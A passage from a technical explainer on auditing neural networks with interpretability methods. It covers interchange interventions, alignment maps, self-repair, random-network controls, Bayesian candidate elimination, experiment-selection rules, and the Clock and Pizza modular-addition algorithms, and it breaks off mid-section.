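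An alignment map can therefore be any invertible function φ of a layer's activations, together with a choice of which coordinates of the result stand for which variable. The intervention then has four steps:

1. Record the layer's activations on the base and on the source.
2. Apply φ to both.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for Z with the source's.
4. Undo φ and run the rest of the network.

The same paper introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a good rotation using gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. It gradually adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after interventions match the candidate's as often as possible. Each variable also needs its own coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

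To delete a candidate, the auditor has to show that it fails under every permitted map. A search that finds no good map is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one. Deleting *only-one* for network P is safe, because no map can separate two inputs whose activations are identical.

### How much disagreement to allow

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compared four candidate algorithms on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to determine whether an amount lay between a lower and an upper price, all given in the prompt. All four algorithms solve this task perfectly, so correct answers could not distinguish between them.

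| Candidate | What the tested variables represent | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | that check, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the pair of prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

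Deleting every candidate that has a single mismatch would leave none. A cut-off of 0.70 keeps all four, 0.80 keeps two, and 0.88 keeps one. Part of the mismatch comes from Alpaca itself, which answered only 85% of the questions correctly. If we rescale the scores so that a random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy is 1, the four candidates get roughly 1.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5. The gap is easier to see on this scale, but the auditor still has to choose a cut-off. The first candidate is a less detailed version of the second, so the top two don't really conflict.

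Sampling adds some error too. With 1,000 random pairs and an IIA of 0.85, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

A more demanding test keeps the alignment map fixed and changes the inputs. Wu and colleagues found a map for the left-boundary candidate using prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. Inserting irrelevant text before the question lowered the two-boundary candidate's score only from 0.86 to 0.83. A map that had fitted only the quirks of its training examples would probably have done much worse.

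### When other components compensate

An intervention can also mislead because the rest of the network responds to it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled (or "ablated") an attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which Hu and colleagues cite, found that the amount of repair varies between attention heads. An auditor may therefore delete the correct candidate if it predicts that removing a component will do serious damage and other components make up for most of the loss.

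*Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much each later component contributes to the repair. The task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The researchers ablated three heads that copy this name to the output. If a later component c contributes x_c to the correct answer before the ablation and y_c after it, its share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i),

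where the sum runs over all later components. Two heads that normally push against the correct name accounted for 39%. Some other heads contributed little at first and began to help only after the ablation.

Some apparent repair may involve no adaptation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that a later component always counteracts an earlier one, so deleting the earlier one also removes the counteracting effect. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a later one always subtracts two thirds of whatever the first adds. Together they add 1. Deleting the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3. A candidate that includes the later component predicts this drop correctly, but one that omits it looks wrong even if the rest of it is right.

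Backups can also make a component look unused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. Ablating A by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because B still equals X. But an interchange intervention, which copies A's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0, changes the output from 0 to 1, showing that A can affect it.

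### What a component does

Even a clear effect may give little evidence about which candidate is right. If the auditor sets h1 to zero on input 10, both *not-both* and *only-one* predict that the output will fall from 1 to 0. The result would show that h1 matters but not what it computes. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in which suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. They recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then working out when and where an intervention should have effects, and which later quantities should change and which should stay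 the same. Copying h1 from 11 to 00 is a test of this kind, because it gives different results for "a OR b" and "a AND NOT b".

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

If a candidate fails under every rotation, the auditor could try maps that bend and stretch the activations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

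1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation pattern that leads to it.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activations. The third lets it turn the result of an interchange into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the auditor attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

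The theorem doesn't apply to networks P and Q because they break the second assumption. Language models probably satisfy it, since the paper shows that transformers with random weights almost surely do if their numbers have unlimited precision.

In experiments with small invertible neural networks as maps, the researchers reached 100% IIA for language models with random weights on the task of naming the recipient, which those models cannot do. An algorithm for comparing pairs of objects also scored above 80% on a small random network. Another algorithm for that task stayed near 50% with every map they tried, and they attribute this to the maps being too small.

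This is a serious problem for a version space, because if every map is allowed and the assumptions hold, no interchange intervention can remove a candidate that gives the right outputs.

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. In their account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues define running an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that a contrived map can satisfy a minimal definition, since a researcher can still use it to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and that a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help. Sutter and colleagues' results give this argument some support. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences with a different set.

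Linear maps, which include rotations, are the most common restriction, partly because later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract. However, researchers have found small networks that store information non-linearly, and a linear restriction could delete the correct candidate for such a network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

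Even linear maps can produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied the candidate that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing whether the units digits produce a carry. A simplified version with two numbers shows how the test can go wrong:

- d is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- s is 0 on ordinary inputs. Setting it to 2 would add ten to the answer, and setting it to −2 would subtract ten.

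The network computes its carries elsewhere. The alignment map can define u = d + s and v = d, with u standing for the carry. This map is linear and invertible, since s = u − v. On 27 + 64, which has a carry, u and v are both 1. On 18 + 11, which has none, u is −1. Copying u from the second sum into the first makes s = −1 − 1 = −2, so the answer drops from 91 to 81, as the candidate predicts. Copying in the other direction adds ten, and copying between two sums that both have a carry changes nothing. The candidate gets a perfect score although the network never uses d.

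The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of such sums right. When they removed the two dimensions their map picked out, the model's accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so it hardly relied on them. They acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden some of the damage. In another model, they found a linear map under which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't change with the subject's gender.

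One suggested test is to move activations to many points in the space that the map picks out and record the output at each one. If a feature is genuine, the activations from ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. For the false carry feature, those activations lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and only the interventions moved them out of it.

### Running the same test on random networks

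*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks: repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and see how often they score as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the p-value is

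p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper tried this on probes, simple models that learn to read a property from a network's activations. Each experiment used 100 random networks:

| Property | Trained network | Result against guessing or a simple baseline | Result against random networks |
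|---|---|---|---|
| whether a film review is positive | BERT | every layer does better, by a wide margin | no layer is significantly better |
| parts of speech | BERT | accuracy peaks in the middle layers | only the middle layers are significantly better, by a smaller margin |
| the location of a named place | Pythia-160m | even the initial word representations do far better | the final layers are significantly better |

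In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained model's initial word representations. These alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so much of the geographical information was present before the layers under study ran.

These experiments concern decoding, but the control also works for interchange interventions. Wu and colleagues searched for alignments in a random network with the same architecture as Alpaca and got IIA scores of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. All of these alignments dropped to 0% when they changed the inputs. The control would also show that a perfect score from Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps isn't evidence about a trained network, because if 100 random networks all reach 100% IIA, the trained network's p-value is 1.

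A low p-value shows only that the trained network contains something random networks lack, not which candidate describes the trained network. The control would probably miss the false carry feature too, because that feature relies on a way of changing the answer by ten, which a random network is unlikely to have.

### Checking every step

Interchange interventions usually compare only the final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that a valid interpretation should also match the network at each step. They divide the network and the candidate into the same number of steps. For each step i, they define α_i, which translates the network's activations after that step into the candidate's variables, and γ_i, which translates the variables back into activations.

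The four axioms cover the combinations of two choices. The auditor can run the candidate from the beginning up to step i, or run only step i, starting from the network's own activations. The auditor can then compare the intermediate values, or put the candidate's result back into the network and compare the final outputs.

| | Compare intermediate values | Compare final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate runs steps 1 to i | Axiom 1: prefix equivalence | Axiom 3: prefix replaceability |
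| Candidate runs step i only | Axiom 2: component equivalence | Axiom 4: component replaceability |

Each comparison must agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. If T_i(x) is the network's activation after step i and H_i(x) is the candidate's state after the same step, Axiom 1 requires

Pr[α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

For Axiom 3, the auditor converts H_i(x) into activations with γ_i, runs the remaining layers, and requires the original output with the same probability.

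Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, half of all inputs hit an error at some step. The auditor can estimate ε by counting failures in random tests. For example, 30 failures in 1,000 tests give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

For their main test case, Palumbo and colleagues trained a small two-block transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as (x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. They concluded that the first block converts the formula into a list of clauses and the second evaluates the formula under different assignments. Attention patterns did not explain the second block well enough, so the researchers used decision trees to work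 out what its neurons compute. They report that this interpretation satisfies the axioms, as does an existing account of a network that does modular addition.

Efficient methods exist for 2-SAT, but five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and the network learned to try them all. An auditor who had listed only the efficient methods would have left that one out.

The researchers regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One limitation is that the axioms never mix values from two different inputs, so unlike an interchange intervention, they don't test what the network would do if one intermediate value conflicted with the rest.

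### Probabilities instead of deletion

Approximate agreement, self-repair and badly chosen maps can all make a correct candidate fail a test. The auditor can allow for this by giving each candidate a probability and updating it with Bayes' rule:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) × P(h) / Σ P(E | k) × P(k).

Here P(h) is the probability of candidate h before the test, P(E | h) is the probability of seeing result E if h is right, and the sum runs over all candidates k. Ordinary deletion is the special case where every P(E | h) is 0 or 1.

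Suppose an auditor gives *not-both* and *only-one* a probability of 45% each, and reserves 10% for algorithms not on the list. The auditor runs four interventions for which *not-both* predicts 1 and *only-one* predicts 0. If one of the candidates is right, each intervention has a 90% chance of giving the result that candidate predicts. If neither is right, both results are equally likely.

| Result | *not-both* | *only-one* | Something else |
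|---|---|---|---|
| before any test | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 0 | 69% | 8% | 24% |
| 1 | 83% | 1% | 16% |

Strict deletion would have removed *only-one* after the first result and *not-both* after the third, leaving no candidates. When we use probabilities instead, the probability of *not-both* recovers after the third result. The chance that the list is incomplete also rises from 10% to 16%, because *not-both* got one in four predictions wrong, more than the expected one in ten.

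The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If the same backup component distorted all four interventions, four results would provide little more evidence than one, and multiplying them would make the auditor overconfident. The 90% figure also needs to be estimated, which an auditor could do by running the same kind of test on networks whose algorithms are already known. If two candidates pass every test equally well, as happened in the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, the results don't change their relative odds.

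*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this Bayesian approach as future work. It suggests reporting the whole set of explanations that remain credible and using the probabilities to choose the experiments that would most reduce the uncertainty.

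## Choosing the experiment that separates the survivors

An experiment can narrow the version space only if the surviving candidates predict different results for it. How much it narrows the space depends on how evenly those predictions divide the candidates, and the auditor can work out this division before running the experiment.

### Halving the version space

Take the black box with three binary inputs again. After it returns yes on 111, eight rules remain, one for each set of inputs that a rule might require to be 1. They divide as follows on three possible next inputs:

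| Next input | Rules that return yes | Rules that return no | Most rules that could remain | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 001 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.81 bit |
| 000 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.54 bit |

The last column treats the eight rules as equally likely. Entropy measures uncertainty, and its formula is

H = −Σ p × log2 p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. It is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely, and 0 when the auditor already knows the answer. Trying 000 is a gamble. A yes would leave a single rule, but seven times out of eight the answer will be no, which leaves seven.

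A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^k ways, so an auditor needs at least log2 N answers to be sure of identifying one of N candidates. For eight rules the minimum is three, which the inputs 011, 101 and 110 achieve because each one tests whether the rule requires the bit that is 0. For the 10^30 programs that Polozov and Gulwani mention, the minimum is 100. Fewer answers can be enough when each has more than two possible values. With ten equally likely values per answer, 30 answers could be enough.

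Sometimes no experiment splits the candidates evenly. If each candidate differs from the rest only on its own rare trigger, testing a trigger rules out just one candidate, unless the trigger belongs to the right one, in which case the test rules out all the others.

Careful choice matters more when fewer experiments separate the candidates. An auditor who picked the next input for the black box at random would still gain 0.85 bits on average, because most of the seven untried inputs are fairly good. But no input separates *not-both* from *only-one*, and the two algorithms disagree on only 6 of the 16 interchange interventions at h1. An auditor choosing at random without repeats would need 2.4 interventions on average to reach one of those six. If only 6 of 16,000 interventions separated the candidates, random choice would take more than 2,000 on average, while an auditor who computed the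 predictions first would still need only one.

### The distinguishing-input loop

To count how the candidates split, the auditor needs a list of them or a compact representation that supports counting. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method that works without either. It uses a solver for logical formulas to build loop-free programs from given components. One application was working out what deliberately obscured malware does. This resembles an audit because the investigator can run the program but can't easily read it.

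The method relies on distinguishing inputs. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, describe the query that finds them, and the whole loop runs like this:

1. Find a program that fits every result so far.
2. Search for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two give different outputs.
3. If the search succeeds, run the black box on that input, record the output and return to step 1.
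4. If no such program and input exist, stop. All the programs that still fit compute the same function.

Each round removes at least one of the two programs, since the box's output can't match both, but it may remove no others. Suppose the hidden rule is "x1 AND x2 AND x3" and the solver finds it straight away. The solver might then compare it with "always yes" and return 000, which removes only "always yes". If it then returned 001, 010, 100, 011, 101 and 110 in that order, each answer would remove one more rule. The loop would take seven rounds, although three well-chosen inputs would be enough.

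In exchange, the auditor gets a definite stopping point without listing the candidates. For XOR, the loop would stop with both algorithms still in the version space. To separate them, step 2 would have to search for an intervention rather than an input, meaning a base input, a source input and a place in the network for which two candidates predict different outputs. This would extend Jha and colleagues' loop, which covers only inputs.

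The black box can be anything the auditor can run. Polgreen and colleagues tested a related approach on the task of finding the formula that turns one image into another. An outside program applied each proposed formula to the image and returned the correct values for some of the pixels that came out wrong. The solver found the formula in 9 of 10 cases this way, but in none when the researchers instead gave it a separate condition for every pixel. A large network has far too many weights to write out as a logical formula, so an auditor would likewise have to run the network and pass the solver a few informative results.

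### Rules for ranking experiments

If several experiments would separate some of the survivors, the auditor needs a way to rank them. The most common is expected information gain:

EIG(e) = H(candidates before e) − Σ P(r) × H(candidates after result r),

where the sum runs over the possible results r of experiment e. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use a simpler form. When every candidate predicts one definite answer, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, so the best question is the one whose answer is least certain. For finding where a new number belongs in a sorted list, this rule reproduces binary search.

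The simpler form fails if the results are noisy. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit but gives the auditor no information about the network. The auditor therefore has to subtract from the result's entropy the uncertainty that would remain even if they knew which candidate was right. If two equally likely candidates predict opposite results, and the intervention gives the right candidate's predicted result 90% of the time, the expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

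A more cautious auditor could choose the experiment whose least helpful result leaves the fewest candidates. The two rules usually select the same experiment, but not always. Suppose one experiment divides eight equally likely candidates into groups of 4 and 4, and another divides them into 5, 1, 1 and 1. The first has the better worst case, leaving 4 candidates instead of 5. The second has the higher expected gain (1.55 bits against 1) and leaves 3.5 candidates on average instead of 4. But the worst-case rule doesn't need probabilities, which an auditor may have no good way to assign.

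Testing the leading candidate against all its rivals, as many researchers would, can give less information than splitting the candidates more evenly. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 28% and eight rivals have 9% each. An experiment that separates the favourite from all the rivals gives an expected 0.86 bits, while one that separates the favourite and two rivals from the other six gives almost 1 bit. The difference is small, but 72% of the time the first experiment removes only the favourite and leaves all eight rivals.

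All these rules look only one step ahead. Tiwari and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

They also tried their rule on 791 text-transformation tasks. In the baseline, a user found and corrected the first wrong output in each round, and 184 tasks finished within four rounds. The entropy rule also finished 184 when it could choose from nearly all the inputs. Over all the tasks, more than 5,000 of its questions were about inputs that the current program already handled correctly, and these questions often served to separate programs that no user was likely to want. When the researchers grouped the inputs by the form of the output and sampled from each group, 717 tasks finished within four rounds and the number of such questions fell to 276. However, the learner stopped with a wrong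 program 193 times, compared with 3 before.

An auditor would probably choose the slower version, because a question that the leading candidate answers correctly can still rule out a rival, even if it looks pointless to someone tidying a spreadsheet. How the programs are sampled matters too. Tiwari and colleagues couldn't calculate probabilities over every program that fitted, so they estimated them from a sample. With only the highest-ranked programs in the sample, the learner stopped wrongly 42 times. Adding some randomly chosen programs reduced this to 3.

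### Unreliable readings

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that call a neural network, for instance to recognise objects in a photograph. If the network misses a baseball bat, the correct program gives the wrong output, and a learner that treats the network's labels as correct deletes that program. The paper's tool, SmartLabel, has the network return a set of labels that very probably includes the right one. Each program then has a set of possible outputs, and SmartLabel deletes a program only if the user's answer is outside that program's set.

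In their example, a user wants to count the handwritten digits above 5. There are four digits, which the network reads as 3, "0 or 8", "6 or 9", and 7. The user gives the answer 2. Four programs can produce it:

| The program counts digits that are | Possible outputs | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3, so delete |
| 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 1, so delete | 2 |
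| below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1, so delete |
| from 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

SmartLabel uses the worst-case rule, so it asks the user to read the second digit, which removes at least one of the four programs. Asking about the third digit might remove none, because all four can still output 2 if that digit is a 9.

SmartLabel identified the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods reached at most 65%, but they also lacked the sets of possible labels, so the difference can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

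SmartLabel can request either a new example or the correct reading of an image it already has. Readings of a network's activations are similarly unreliable, so an auditor could use part of the budget to check an alignment map before relying on it to delete candidates.

### Choosing ablations to explain why a model works

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, compares several selection rules on the same tasks. The aim is to find out why a machine-learning model performs well, for example whether it uses a real pattern in the data or a shortcut. The experiments are ablations and other changes to the model or its data. Each candidate explanation h has a current probability p_h and predicts a number m_h(e) for experiment e, such as the model's accuracy afterwards. Guo's rule chooses the experiment whose predictions have the largest variance:

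V(e) = Σ p_h × (m_h(e) − μ(e))², where μ(e) = Σ p_h × m_h(e).

The same quantity is also a sum over pairs of explanations, in which each pair h and k contributes

p_h × p_k × (m_h(e) − m_k(e))².

The auditor can see which disagreement between explanations makes an experiment worth running. In Guo's worked example, three explanations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The variance of the predictions is 0.0676, and the disagreement between the first two explanations accounts for 80% of it.

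If the noise is the same for every explanation and experiment, this rule ranks experiments exactly as Box and Hill's 1967 criterion does. It also approximates expected information gain when the predictions are close together compared with the noise. When they are far apart, the rule and expected information gain can rank experiments differently. Suppose four explanations are equally likely and there is almost no noise. In one experiment, two of them predict 0.1 and two predict 0.9, so the variance is 0.16. In another, they predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the variance is only 0.05. The variance rule selects the first experiment, which yields 1 bit of information, although the second would identify the right explanation at once.

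Guo's version of testing the favourite has a different weakness. It compares the favourite's prediction with the rivals' average prediction. If the favourite predicts 0.5 and two equally likely rivals predict 0 and 1, that average is also 0.5, so the experiment gets the lowest possible score even though it would separate all three.

The main test used simulated tasks, 1,250 for each condition. Each task had five explanations and ten experiments, of which the planner could run four. Three of the ten separated the explanations less well than the others, and there was a 58% chance that the initial evidence favoured a particular wrong explanation. After each result, the planner updated its probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. Guo then made the planner's assumptions wrong, either by adding random errors to the predictions or by making the results noisier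 than the planner assumed. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each rule led to the right explanation:

| Condition | Random choice | Testing the favourite | Expected information gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate forecasts and noise level | 95.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| forecast errors of 0.5 | 75.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| forecast errors of 1.0 | 50.3 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
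| twice the assumed noise | 86.3 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| three times the assumed noise | 73.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.7 |

With accurate forecasts, choosing experiments at random works nearly as well as the other rules. With forecast errors of 0.5, the variance rule beats random choice by 19 percentage points. It also beats testing the favourite by 3.2 points, a statistically clear difference, but it doesn't differ clearly from expected information gain anywhere in the table. With errors of 1.0, all three informed rules are right in only about 65% of tasks. The experiments still help, since guessing would be right 20% of the time, but a better selection rule can't make up for candidates whose predictions are badly wrong.

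The choice of experiment matters more when the list of explanations is longer. With 12 explanations, 24 candidate experiments and forecast errors of 0.5, random choice fell to 52.3% after four experiments, while the variance rule reached 93.6%.

Guo also tested the rules on classifiers trained to recognise handwritten digits, with two shortcuts planted in the data. The six explanations differed in how strong the real signal and the shortcuts were. The seven interventions flipped, randomised or removed one of the shortcuts, or scrambled the image. Guo estimated the predictions from 24 sets of training runs and tested the rules on 25 others. After one intervention, expected information gain identified the right explanation in 93% of cases, the variance rule in 89%, random choice in 83% and testing the favourite in 81%. Choosing the intervention with the highest expected accuracy identified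 it in only 62%. A researcher who looks for the best-performing version of a model may therefore learn slowly why it works. After two interventions, expected information gain and the variance rule identified the right explanation every time.

Guo listed all the explanations and experiments in advance, and the right explanation was always on the list. The method can't add new explanations, so it can't recover if the right one is missing. The explanations are also coarser than the candidate algorithms in an audit, because they describe what a model depends on but not the steps of its calculation.

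The variance rule is much faster to compute than expected information gain. With 100 explanations and 200 experiments, scoring took about 10 microseconds with the variance rule and 58 milliseconds with expected information gain. This difference will seldom matter to an auditor whose experiments each take minutes.

### Generating candidates along the way

In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) generate their candidates from data rather than listing them in advance. They study simulated agents that repeatedly choose between options and learn from the rewards. After each experiment, their system trains many small neural networks on all the data so far, with a penalty that encourages each network to use few internal variables, and keeps several that fit well as the current candidates.

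The next experiment is a table that fixes which choices will earn a reward on each trial. The system starts from a random table and changes one entry at a time. It keeps a change if the candidates' behaviour becomes easier to tell apart, meaning each candidate assigns a higher probability to its own simulated choices than the others do. It repeats this from 128 random starting tables and runs the experiment with the best table it finds.

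The researchers measured whether the resulting model behaved like the agent, whether its internal states changed in the same way, and whether it had the same structure, meaning the same diagram of which variables affect which. After 100 experiments, the structure was right in all eight runs for both agents. Random rewards took 1,000 experiments to achieve this. A type of reward schedule that experts use also took 1,000 for one agent, and never succeeded for the other. Because the researchers inferred the models from behaviour alone, with a preference for simple structures, they could not distinguish between two equally simple algorithms that always behave alike.

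Éltető and colleagues also cite studies in which random experiments beat chosen ones because the candidate models were wrong. Those models made a narrow range of conditions look important, so the chosen experiments concentrated there. This gives auditors another reason to keep some tests random.

### Clock and Pizza

Clock and Pizza, the two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues proposed for modular addition, show what a discriminating experiment looks like when the outputs agree. Both place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. If neighbouring multiples on that circle are an angle w apart, the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is

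- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, so no pair of inputs makes one algorithm right and the other wrong. The extra factor in Pizza only changes the size of the scores. It is 1 when a and b are equal and falls to about 0.03 when they are almost opposite each other on the circle.

An auditor who can see the scores can therefore measure how much they depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues call this measure distance irrelevance, and their figures of 0.17 and 0.85 are values of it. The measure wouldn't work on a perfect Clock, which would give every correct answer the same score and leave no variation to divide up. In the network they classed as Clock, the scores varied with a + b. The formula doesn't predict this variation, and the researchers attribute it to imperfections in the last step.

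For a second measurement, the auditor computes the gradient of the score for c with respect to the vector that represents a, which describes how small changes to that vector would change the score. The auditor does the same for b and takes the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Zhong and colleagues call the average similarity gradient symmetricity. Pizza starts by averaging the two vectors, so the same change to either one has the same effect and the similarity is always 1. Clock multiplies parts of one vector by parts of the other, and differentiating its formula gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs of inputs.

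The third is an intervention. The networks use several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and Zhong and colleagues removed all but a few of them. If the network runs Pizza, it should then fail on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circles, because the midpoint of such a pair lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but their sums differ. If the network runs Clock, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how far apart the numbers are.

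| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Network with standard attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | high | low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | the same for all distances | lower for nearly opposite numbers | 100% | 91.4% |

With a single circle left, the network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances. Damaging the networks therefore made them differ in accuracy, which no input could do.

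The constant-attention network fits Pizza closely on all three measurements. The other network does not fit Clock as closely, because its gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is a third of the way from Clock's ideal value to Pizza's. It may be running a mixture of the two algorithms. When the researchers trained networks with varying blends of constant and standard attention, the readings shifted from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and they suggest that some networks use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

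The list of candidates was also incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers the researchers trained met their strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and only about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. An auditor who considered only Clock and Pizza would have had no suitable candidate for most of these networks.

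### When two candidates count as different

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each circle's neurons respond to a group of possible answers that includes the right one. The groups differ between circles, and only the right answer fits them all well.

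This account predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this in networks of both kinds, across moduli of very different sizes. They compare the two algorithms to two programs for the same search method, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in trained networks. To test this beyond the two published networks, they trained 703 networks with each kind of attention and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. For both types, a and b were close together in most of these pairs. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two types were 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from a network that receives the two numbers separately.

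Their results on gradient symmetricity support the claim less. On the same kind of measure, the two types of attention were 0.78 apart, and the largest distance between any two types of network was 1.35. The researchers call the gap small in their text but a "very strong difference" in their table. They also note that neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance separates the two types in every case. They attribute this to standard attention acting as a weak non-linearity, so that a few neurons carry the kind of combined term that Clock relies on but most do not. This would also explain the reading of 0.33.

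The evidence therefore supports a shared general method better than it supports identical networks. Whether Clock and Pizza should be one entry in a version space or two depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to know how the network combines several circles to find the answer, McCracken and colleagues' description covers both, and separating them would waste experiments. If the auditor wants to predict which sums will fail when part of the network is missing, the two have to stay separate because they predict different failures. In general, an auditor can treat two candidates as different if an experiment relevant to the audit would give noticeably different results under each.

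The auditor should decide how finely to divide the possibilities before ranking experiments, because expected information gain depends on that choice. Suppose the list contains Clock and three minor variants of Pizza, each with a probability of 25%. Experiment X separates Clock from all three variants. Experiment Y separates Clock and one variant from the other two. Over the full list, Y has the higher expected information gain, at 1 bit against 0.81. But if the auditor only wants to know whether the network runs Clock or Pizza, X removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty, while Y removes an average of 0.31. Tiwari and colleagues' general definition allows for this, since its hypotheses can be abstractions with just enough detail to answer the auditor's question.

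## What remains when every test has been passed

An audit can end with several candidates that have passed every test. If no amount of the permitted evidence could single one out, the problem is called non-identifiability, a term statisticians use when data cannot determine a model's parameters. Méloux and colleagues measured how common this is by training networks so small that a computer could search through their possible explanations.

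### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways. The circuit-first search works like this:

1. List every circuit that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed, and keep those that still compute XOR perfectly.
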